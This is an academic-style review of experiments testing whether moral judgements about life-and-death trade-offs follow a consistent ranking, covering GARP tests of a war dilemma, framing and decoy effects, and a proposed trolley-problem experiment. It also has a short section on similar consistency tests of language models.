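GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, tests whether all of a person's answers could come from one ranking. Write (c, s) for an outcome that spares c million civilians and saves s million soldiers. The test draws three kinds of inference:

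- A chosen outcome ranks at least as high as every other outcome on its menu.
- An outcome ranks strictly above another if it spares at least as many civilians and saves at least as many soldiers, with more of at least one.
- These comparisons carry over in chains. If x ranks at least as high as y, and y strictly above z, then x ranks strictly above z.

A person violates GARP if her answers imply both that x ranks at least as high as y and that y ranks strictly above x. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a consumer's choices satisfy GARP exactly when maximising some utility function would produce them (Seror, 2024, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*).

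Two of the 21 scenarios show how a violation arises. In the first war, killing two million civilians would save all six million soldiers. In the second, killing four million would save all five million. The table shows the menus, in millions.

| Civilians spared | Soldiers saved, first war | Soldiers saved, second war |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 0 |
| 3 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 6 | 5 |

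The menus cross. With no civilians spared, the first war saves more soldiers, and with two million spared, the second does.

Suppose a participant kills no civilians in the first war, choosing (2, 0), but kills all four million in the second, choosing (0, 5). Her first choice implies that (2, 0) is at least as good as (0, 6), which is better than (0, 5). Her second implies that (0, 5) is at least as good as (2, 2), which is better than (2, 0). Each outcome would therefore have to be strictly better than the other, which is impossible. She refuses to bomb when each civilian death saves three soldiers, but bombs as heavily as she can when it saves only 1.25.

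### How often people were consistent

A participant could make up to 152 violations in 21 scenarios. Guzmán and colleagues compared people with several kinds of simulated agent. One kind answered at random. Another drew each answer from those real participants had given in that scenario, so it responded to the numbers at stake as people did on average but had no ranking of its own. A third copied a participant who had made no violations, then changed one answer at random to simulate an accidental error. The table covers the war in which neither group was willing.

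| Who answered | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Those who made any compromise | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Those who switched between extremes | 53% | 88% | 0 |
| Random agents | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Agents responding only to the numbers | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Consistent agents with one slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

In the other two wars, 77 or 78 per cent of participants made no violations.

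The large gap between people and the second kind of agent is less informative than it looks, because such an agent might take one answer from a pacifist and the next from someone who would bomb every city, so it is bound to contradict itself. The gap shows that each person's answers fit together, but not how the person arrived at them. The comparison with agents that made one mistake is a harder test, and people did better than those agents too.

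### Weights that moved with willingness

To find out what people cared about, Guzmán and colleagues fitted a function to the average answer in each scenario:

v(c, s) = α^(1/σ) c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) s^((σ−1)/σ).

The weight on civilians is α, and σ determines how strongly the answer responds to the number of soldiers each civilian death would save. The estimates of σ were all close to 2. At exactly 2, the function becomes

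v(c, s) = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s),

so each additional survivor in a group adds less than the one before, and the best answer tends to be a compromise. The third column below shows how many soldiers one more civilian is worth when equal numbers of each survive. The last two apply the simplified function to a war in which killing four million civilians would save all six million soldiers.

| War | α | Soldiers per civilian | Soldiers saved | Civilians killed |
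|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported it | 0.49 | about 1 | 3.7 million | 2.4 million |
| Neither group willing | 0.61 | 1.25 | 2.9 million | 2.0 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2 | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |

These figures are averages and may not describe any individual participant. If half of the participants spared every civilian and half saved every soldier, the average would look like a compromise, even though no participant had made one.

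The individual answers are better evidence that people changed their ranking between wars but kept to one ranking within each. About 78 per cent of participants gave different answers in their two wars. Of these, 49 per cent made no violations in either war, and 86 per cent made seven or fewer in both. The changes were mostly defensible. In matching scenarios, 69 per cent of participants never chose more deaths for a group when it was unwilling than when it was willing, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of agents that responded only to the numbers.

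Both the axioms and holism about reasons allow such changes, but testing choices against GARP cannot show whether a civilian's support for a war makes her death less bad.

### Simple rules that pass

Anyone who always spares every civilian, or always saves every soldier, passes the test automatically. Of the 1,745 participants, 367 gave the same extreme answer all 42 times, and others did so in one of their two wars. Without the people who gave only one extreme answer, the share with no violations when neither group was willing falls from 71 per cent to between 53 and 59 per cent, which is still far above the share among simulated agents without a ranking.

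Guzmán and colleagues consider the people who compromised to be the critical test. Their claim that "no inflexible rule can produce GARP-respecting compromises" is false for the 21 menus. Someone who always takes the middle option, and chooses the one that saves more soldiers when two options share the middle, makes no violations, although she pays attention only to where an option comes in the list. The same habit would make her look highly inconsistent in an experiment that added options at one end.

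Someone following this rule would compromise whenever possible. Participants who compromised did so 58 per cent of the time when they could, so many of them must not have been following the rule. But the example shows that a person can pass this test without weighing civilians against soldiers.

It also weakens the argument that the judgments must have been intuitive. Guzmán and colleagues calculate that a participant who tried to stay consistent by conscious reasoning might have to keep track of 435 comparisons. But she could instead choose a rule at the start, such as killing at most one million civilians and saving as many soldiers as that allows. Following this rule produces no violations either, and she would only have to remember one sentence.

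### Counting the living or the dead

GARP needs an assumption about what people value, because someone who thought all outcomes equally good could choose anything without contradicting herself. Guzmán and colleagues assume that saving more soldiers is better if no more civilians die, and that saving more civilians is better if no more soldiers die. According to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025), the utilitarian answer in the switch case rests on the stronger assumption that the larger number of lives is always worth more. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five can accept the weaker assumption.

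Comparing options by the number of lives saved is hard to dispute within one scenario, but more questionable between scenarios. Participants saw how many people would die, and the researchers converted these figures into lives saved. Because the number of people at risk varied, the same number of lives saved could mean very different numbers of deaths.

If a participant chooses (1, 3) in the first war in the table of menus and (0, 5) in the second, her answers count as a violation. Her first choice implies that (1, 3) ranks at least as high as (0, 6), and therefore above (0, 5), but she then chooses (0, 5) when (1, 3) is available. Yet (1, 3) means that one million civilians and three million soldiers die in the first war, but three million civilians and two million soldiers die in the second. She could easily think the first outcome much better, and if she ranks outcomes by who dies, her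 two answers are consistent.

Conversely, someone who chooses (2, 0) in the first war and (2, 2) in the second passes the test, even though no ranking by deaths can produce both choices if fewer deaths are better. In the first war, she lets six million soldiers die rather than kill two million civilians. In the second, she accepts the deaths of two million civilians and three million soldiers rather than the deaths of five million soldiers.

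Whether choices are consistent depends on which differences between outcomes count, as with Maurice's holidays. The high pass rate is some evidence that a ranking by lives saved describes many participants well, since people who thought in another way would be unlikely to satisfy GARP so often. But participants who gave extreme answers pass whether the test counts lives saved or deaths, and the others might pass more or less often if it counted deaths.

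### No decoys on the menus

Experiments with decoys seem to show that moral judgments don't follow a consistent ranking. The war study doesn't contradict them, because it could not have found an attraction effect. On each of its 21 menus, every step from one option to the next spares fewer civilians and saves more soldiers, so no option is clearly worse than another, as a decoy would be. A participant could have been as susceptible to decoys as anyone in Hao and Lewis's experiments and still have made no violations.

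No menu contains another, so the study never tested contraction or expansion consistency in their simplest form, by adding or removing an option. It came closest with two scenarios that share the outcomes (3, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 4). The fourth outcome is (0, 6) in the first scenario and (0, 7) in the second. Suppose a participant chose (2, 2) in the first and (1, 4) in the second. The new fourth option might have led her to save more soldiers. But these two answers alone would not violate GARP, which would treat (2, 2) and (1, 4) as equally good because each ranks at least as high as the other and neither ranks strictly higher.

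The study also asked for the same kind of answer every time, so it does not challenge the finding by Landy and colleagues that moral judgments can reverse between tasks. A person may have a stable ranking across 21 similar questions and a different one when asked to fill in a number.

There appears to be no published replication of the war study and no other GARP test of people's judgments about life and death. How far the result extends beyond this one dilemma is unknown.

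### One system or two

Guzmán and colleagues explain their results with what they call a moral trade-off system, an unconscious process with three parts. One part assigns weights to the competing values and builds a temporary ranking of outcomes, another represents the available options, and a third finds the one that ranks highest. People would be aware only of the result, a feeling that one answer is most right.

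They contrast this with Greene's dual-process theory, in which an emotional alarm against doing harm competes with slower reasoning about the number of lives. In 2012 the psychologist Fiery Cushman and Greene suggested that the alarm is absolute, so that a person cannot weigh it against other values, and they called for tests of this idea. If they were right, people should spare every civilian when the alarm prevails and save every soldier when reasoning prevails. But 71 per cent of participants compromised in at least one of their two wars. In each war, 85 per cent of those who compromised did so at least three times, too often to be accidental.

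This is strong evidence against an absolute demand, at least in this dilemma. Greene responded in a letter to the journal, writing in its title that his theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments". In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) argued that he had missed the main point, because even if his theory allows compromises, it has no mechanism that would make a long series of them consistent. To illustrate this, they had simulated people in their original article who gave consistent extreme answers and compromised only at random. The simulated people made a median of three violations, and 39 per cent made none.

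The reply shows that the dual-process theory does not predict consistency, but not that the theory rules it out. Cosmides and colleagues mention a version in which the mind combines an aversion to harm with a count of the lives saved. If the mind gave each a stable weight, it would produce a single ranking, and the person's answers would satisfy GARP. Answers that satisfy GARP can show that someone chooses as if she had a ranking, but not whether one process or two produced it.

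Other evidence more strongly challenges the theory's claims about speed. Quinlan and Cohen describe an experiment in which people gave a quick first answer to each dilemma and then a considered one. When the considered answer favoured saving the greater number, the first answer had already done so 87.5 per cent of the time, so slow reasoning had seldom overruled a quick refusal. In another study, with more than 1,400 participants, neither time pressure nor a distracting task changed how often people chose to act. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene agrees that the conflict is not between a fast process and a slow one, and concludes that his theory needs revision. But he maintains, mainly because of studies of people with brain damage, that emotional and rational processes are distinct.

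### GARP tests on language models

In October 2024, Seror applied GARP to the moral opinions of 39 language models. The models rated their agreement with five statements from 0 to 5. Only one statement, that it is acceptable to risk harming a few people if this will save many, concerned saving lives. Each model first answered freely, then chose one of 100 sets of ratings in each of 160 rounds. The sets in a round all satisfied the same constraint, so the model could move one rating further in a given direction only by moving another less, much as a shopper with a fixed budget must buy less of one good to buy more of another.

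Seror measured how far each model's answers were from satisfying GARP, rather than requiring no violations, because the 100 sets might leave out the one a consistent model would choose. He compared each result with 1,000 simulations that chose at random from the same sets. Seven models came closer to GARP than at least 95 per cent of the simulations. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have done so by chance. This is some sign of a ranking in a few models, but 30 of the 39 could not be distinguished from random choice even at a more lenient threshold of 90 per cent. Some models picked "Option 1" repeatedly, and one wrote that its choice was random because it had no personal preferences.

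This is a much lower standard than the one most participants met in the war study, and the models are now two years old. The task may also have been the difficulty, since comparing 100 lists of five ratings is far harder than dividing a sum in two. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that in an earlier study GPT-3.5, an even older model, scored above 0.997 on average, where 1 means no violations, when it divided budgets between two goods. Those tasks included sharing money with another person, and the model was more consistent than people in comparable experiments.

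*From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) instead varied the number of options. Llama-3-70b often chose the action that respected authority from several options, but disagreed with that action when asked about it alone. When given a list, GPT-4o rarely chose actions that protected sanctity, but it fairly often agreed with them individually. Neither pattern proves that a model lacks a ranking, because an action can be the least bad on a list and still be wrong, or be acceptable without being the best. To distinguish these possibilities from real inconsistency, the list would have to include the option of doing nothing.

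## Whether the observed departures are mistakes or moral reasons at work

Critics of moral intuition say that people are making mistakes when their answers change with the menu of options or the wording of the question. Defenders of menu dependence say that some of these changes are responses to reasons. Both sides expect answers to change, so an experiment that shows only that they do cannot settle which side is right.

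### The argument against moral intuitions

Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, gave the best-known argument that such changes discredit moral intuitions, meaning moral beliefs that people do not infer from other beliefs. He counts effects of wording and of the order of cases as framing effects. In outline:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and they ought to know this, the intuitions are not justified without confirmation from other beliefs.
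2. If moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in some circumstances, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So moral intuitions formed in those circumstances are not justified without confirmation.

He concludes that "no moral intuitions are justified noninferentially". He extends his claim from many intuitions to all of them by arguing that an informed person should assume any given intuition has a large chance of being wrong, unless she has a special reason to think it belongs to a more reliable class. But if she has such a reason, she is no longer relying on the intuition alone.

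The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but questions the second and third. A framing effect can be statistically significant even if most people would give the same answer either way. Reliability depends on how likely the framing is to determine a person's answer, and she thinks the experiments show that it is less likely to do so than Sinnott-Armstrong supposes.

Suppose a change of wording turns an even split into 60 to 40, which is about the average effect that McDonald and colleagues (2021) found after correcting for missing studies. At least 10 per cent of people must then answer differently under the two wordings. Each of them is wrong under at least one wording, so at least 5 per cent of all answers across the two wordings are wrong. The same rough calculation gives 25 per cent for Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

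These figures are minimums, because the totals hide anyone who switches in the opposite direction and because an answer that never changes can still be wrong. If two people consistently give opposite answers to the footbridge case, at most one of them is right. The philosopher Joshua May has argued that framing effects are too small and too rare to undermine moral beliefs. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) dispute his estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* and argue that the effects would be a problem for moral beliefs even if they were as small as he says.

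Neither side's figures settle the question about menus. The second premise is plausible for wording and order because hardly anyone thinks they affect what is right. But if the available options do affect what is right, responding to them makes an intuition more reliable. The argument also threatens both sides, since Unger's view that extra options cannot matter rests on an intuition too. Anyone who uses the argument against menu dependence first needs a way to tell which changes in judgment are errors.

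### Judging both versions together

One way to tell whether a departure is a mistake or reflects a moral reason is to show people both versions of a case and see whether they stand by their different answers. Hao and Lewis cite work by Barak-Corren and colleagues (2018) as evidence that answers to classic problems such as the trolley problem can change when people judge cases together rather than separately.

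Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, tested this with seven policy problems. In one, 600 children will die in an epidemic unless an official vaccinates them, but the vaccine will kill 480 of them. One official refuses to kill any children, and all 600 die, while another vaccinates them. In each of the seven problems, acting led to 80 per cent as many losses as doing nothing.

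48 students rated the officials' decisions one at a time, on a scale from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 8 (strongly approve). On problems where they had endorsed an absolute rule against causing the harm, they rated acting (4.30) and not acting (4.07) almost the same. On the other problems, they rated acting at 5.39 and not acting at 4.17. About two months later, 32 of the students rated both decisions side by side. They clearly preferred acting on all seven problems, whether or not they had endorsed a rule against it. They even rated not acting lower where they had endorsed the rule (3.55) than where they had not (3.96).

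The students therefore did not stand by their earlier reluctance to approve of acting. But this doesn't show that they would also drop an objection to pushing the man off the footbridge. The 480 children whom the vaccine kills would have died anyway, so vaccination leaves nobody worse off, whereas the man on the bridge would have lived. Seeing the two decisions together may have helped students notice that their rule against killing served little purpose in the vaccine case.

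Joint evaluation has drawbacks as a test. It draws attention to whatever differs between the options, which in these problems was mainly the size of the loss, and it may lead people to give matching answers to look consistent. Some conflicts also remain after joint evaluation. The Experimental Philosophy Blog points out that a person can have several stable intuitions that contradict each other, as philosophers do when they set out a puzzle. If someone compares the two wordings of the disease problem and still feels drawn to a different answer for each, her intuitions are stable, but she has an inconsistency to resolve.

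Secondary permissibility does fairly well on this test, at least among philosophers. Kamm, Pummer and Graham have compared the two menus in the trolley puzzle at length and still think the bystander may hurl the man on only one of them. By contrast, it is hard to imagine a coastguard dispatcher defending her decision to fly south by citing a boat she was never going to visit. Participants' behaviour fits this. Hao and Lewis found fewer reversals when people saw both decoys in one session than when they saw them a day apart, and suggest that people remembered the earlier question. If so, people who recognised a choice tended to repeat their answer rather than treat the new decoy as a reason to change it. But people in the single session also spent less time on each choice, which may itself have weakened the effect.

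### Order, expertise and repetition

Errors might also fade as people gain experience. The effect of case order is a good test of this, since order has no bearing on what is right. People tend to approve of diverting the trolley if they judge the switch case first, but to disapprove if they have just judged the footbridge case.

There are two common explanations. People may want to appear consistent, so after refusing to push they also refuse to divert. Or the footbridge case may alert them to something they had overlooked in the switch case, such as the wrong of sacrificing a person who was safe. If people only want to look consistent, their judgments of the two cases should move towards each other. If one case reveals something about the other, perhaps only one judgment will move, and it could do so in either direction.

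*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) compared these explanations in five studies with 1,023 participants, most of them laypeople. In the first study, participants acted as judges in two cases about a hospital patient who wanted to end his life there so that his organs could save two people. He had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. Across the studies, changing the order altered judgments of one case in a pair but not the other. Sometimes the two judgments moved further apart, which a wish to look consistent cannot explain. But when the researchers tried to draw attention to the supposedly overlooked facts in other ways, they did not get the same effect, so the second explanation is also in doubt.

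An order effect could still result from learning. If the footbridge case teaches people something about the switch case, those who saw the switch case first answered it with less information. But everyone has the same information after judging both cases, so the order should no longer matter if they reconsider the switch case. If it still does, at least one group is mistaken.

Expertise does not seem to remove the problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for order effects among professional philosophers. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) cites their work as part of the evidence that several morally irrelevant influences on laypeople also affect moral philosophers.

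Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people three times, about a week apart, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not". Only the characters' names changed between the first two sessions. The table shows how often people's answers moved from one side of the midpoint to the other.

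| Dilemma | First to second session (288 people) | Second to third session (241 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | 20% | 16% |
| Push a man off a footbridge | 10% | 7% |
| Kill a patient for his organs | 8% | 6% |
| Average of all six | 14% | 12% |

These reversals were large, averaging more than three points on the scale, and good reasons do not seem to explain many of them. Only about a fifth came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it. People who reversed an answer between the first two sessions were also much more likely to reverse it again by the third, whereas someone persuaded by an argument would normally keep the new view. However, 46 per cent of people never crossed the midpoint of the scale on any dilemma between the first two sessions.

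Repetition therefore helped only slightly, and part of the improvement may be due to the loss of 47 participants. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that choices about lives must meet a high standard of reliability, as an aeroplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard. But nothing relevant changed between sessions, so these reversals are not context effects. They show how much people's answers vary anyway, and an experimenter who changes the menu between sessions has to allow for that.

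The persistence of menu effects among experts is also ambiguous evidence. Wiegmann, Meyer and Horvath found that expert philosophers are no less susceptible to extra options than other people. If extra options really give people reasons, experts should respond to them as much as anyone, so both sides would predict this result. We would have learned more if the effect had disappeared among experts.

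### Comparing the pattern with a principle

A moral principle predicts which options should gain approval and which should not. Kamm's principle makes no prediction about the menus that Shallow and colleagues used, because pushing and switching harm different people.

A principle broader than Kamm's might allow pushing whenever it replaces a permissible act that would kill more people. More students approved of a switch that killed two people than of one that killed four, so on this principle they should have rated pushing higher beside the switch that killed two. Shallow and colleagues reported the opposite, a similarity effect in which students rated pushing lower beside that switch. The experiment did not test Kamm's own principle, so this result does not count against it.

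Moral principles do not explain the effect of the decoys in Hao and Lewis's rescue plans either, since no plausible principle makes one plan better just because another would save fewer people with the same probability. But a decoy could still affect a sensible choice by giving information.

### How a worse option can carry information

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, argue that we should expect reversals from people who choose well but cannot evaluate options exactly. In their model, a person roughly estimates each option's overall value and also compares the options feature by feature. Multiplying probabilities by numbers of lives is hard, but it is easy to see that 25 is more than 22. She then chooses the option with the highest expected value given both kinds of evidence.

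In a simplified version, an official has to choose between plans A and B and has no idea which is better. She then learns that B is better than a third plan, D. If she knows nothing else, six rankings are equally likely.

| Ranking, best first | Is B better than D? | Is B better than A? |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, D | Yes | Yes |
| B, D, A | Yes | Yes |
| A, B, D | Yes | No |
| A, D, B | No | No |
| D, A, B | No | No |
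| D, B, A | No | Yes |

Before the comparison, B is better than A in three of the six rankings, so the chance that B is better than A is 1/2. Learning that B is better than D rules out the last three rows. B is better than A in two of the remaining three, so the chance rises to 2/3. The official now has a good reason to choose B, although she would never choose D.

The full model reproduces the main pattern in Wedell's gambles, including the lack of an effect when the decoy was worse than both other options. The reversals disappear if the model can calculate values exactly. The full model also produces the similarity effect.

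This reasoning assumes that D is an ordinary plan that happened to be worse than B. Suppose instead that an experimenter tosses a coin to choose between A and B, then invents a slightly worse version of the chosen plan. If B comes up, B will be better than D whether or not it is better than A, so the chance that B is better than A stays at 1/2. Participants in decoy experiments are in this position, though they may not know it, and so is the dispatcher whose mechanic adds a boat to influence her choice.

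The account works better for rescue plans that require arithmetic than for conflicts between values. The dispatcher knows who is in each boat but has difficulty deciding how much a child's life counts relative to an adult's. She already knows that saving three children is better than saving two, however much a child counts, so she learns nothing about that question from a boat with two children.

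Even a sensible method can lead to bad choices. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, gave people gambles worth between 8 and 17 points on average. Decoys had a clear effect when the two main gambles were equally valuable and when they differed by 3 points, but no detectable effect when they differed by 6 or 9. The effect at 3 points depended on leaving out five participants who often chose the decoy. If choices between rescue plans work the same way, a decoy could sometimes lead an official to save 8 people on average instead of 11, but would rarely cause a larger loss.

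Hao and Lewis favour the account by Howes and colleagues, but their data give it only weak support. Students who more often reversed towards the target also chose money gambles with a higher average value, but there was no such relationship for rescue plans. Even the result for gambles may be partly an artefact. The two main gambles in each set were worth almost the same, so students lost value mainly by choosing decoys, and a pair of choices counts as a target reversal only if the student avoided the decoy both times.

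The account can excuse an official who must decide quickly, cannot do the calculation and has no reason to distrust the options she is given. She has used the available evidence well, even if she picks the worse plan. If she has time to do the multiplication, or knows that another person added the decoy to influence her, the account explains her mistake but does not excuse it.

It also does not make the decoy a moral reason. The third plan is evidence about which of the other two is better, so an official who knew their exact values could ignore it. The bystander in Kamm's puzzle knows exactly what each act would do to everyone. If the possibility of turning the trolley matters to her, it matters because it affects what she is permitted to do to the man.

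### An experiment to separate the two effects

A new experiment could use this difference. It would start with the smaller menu in Kamm's puzzle, where the bystander can only hurl the man or do nothing. The experimenter would then add different third options and ask, for each menu, which acts are permissible and which one the bystander should choose. All outcomes would be certain, so that participants don't have to calculate anything.

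| Third option | Approval of hurling if secondary permissibility is at work | Approval of hurling if there is an attraction effect |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley onto the same man, killing him | Rises | Rises |
| Turn the trolley onto a different man, killing him | No change | Rises |
| Hurl the same man in a way that kills him | No change | Rises |
| Turn the trolley onto the same man, but the switch is locked | No change | Rises if comparison alone is enough |

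The changes are relative to a menu with only hurling and doing nothing. The first row does not distinguish between the explanations, because turning the trolley is a permissible act that hurling could replace and is also worse for the man. The third row is the cleanest test. Hurling a man to his death is obviously worse than hurling him and paralysing him, so it should be an effective decoy. But most people think that killing him this way would be wrong even if it were the only way to save the five, so on Kamm's principle this option cannot make the lesser harm permissible.

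The locked switch tests whether the bystander has to be able to turn the trolley, as Kamm's principle requires. But in the model by Howes and colleagues, comparing an option with an unavailable one may still be informative. This prediction is less certain because experiments on unavailable options have had conflicting results and mostly used options that were better than the target.

If approval rose only in the first two rows, people would seem to be following a broader principle that allows the least harmful substitute for any permissible killing, whoever the victim is. Comparing the rows also keeps the number of options constant, as Hao and Lewis did.

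Each participant should judge the two-option menu and one of the larger menus about a week apart, in random order. Some people will change their minds even without a new option. If 10 per cent do, as they did about the footbridge, that would be 30 out of 300, probably about 15 in each direction. If a larger menu led another 30 people to accept hurling, there would be about 45 reversals towards it and 15 away from it. A separate group should judge the two-option menu both times, to measure how often people change their minds anyway.

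In a separate session, participants should also say whether the bystander may turn the trolley onto the man when her only alternative is to do nothing. Under Kamm's principle, the possibility of turning can make hurling permissible only for those who answer yes. An attraction effect should appear among those who answer no as well, as long as they think that killing the man is worse than paralysing him.

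Finally, the experimenter should show people their own answers to the two menus and ask those who changed their minds whether they stand by the difference. People who were following the principle should say yes, and explain that the man would otherwise have faced something worse. People influenced by a decoy should be more likely to revise one of their answers, or to give a reason that has nothing to do with the third option.
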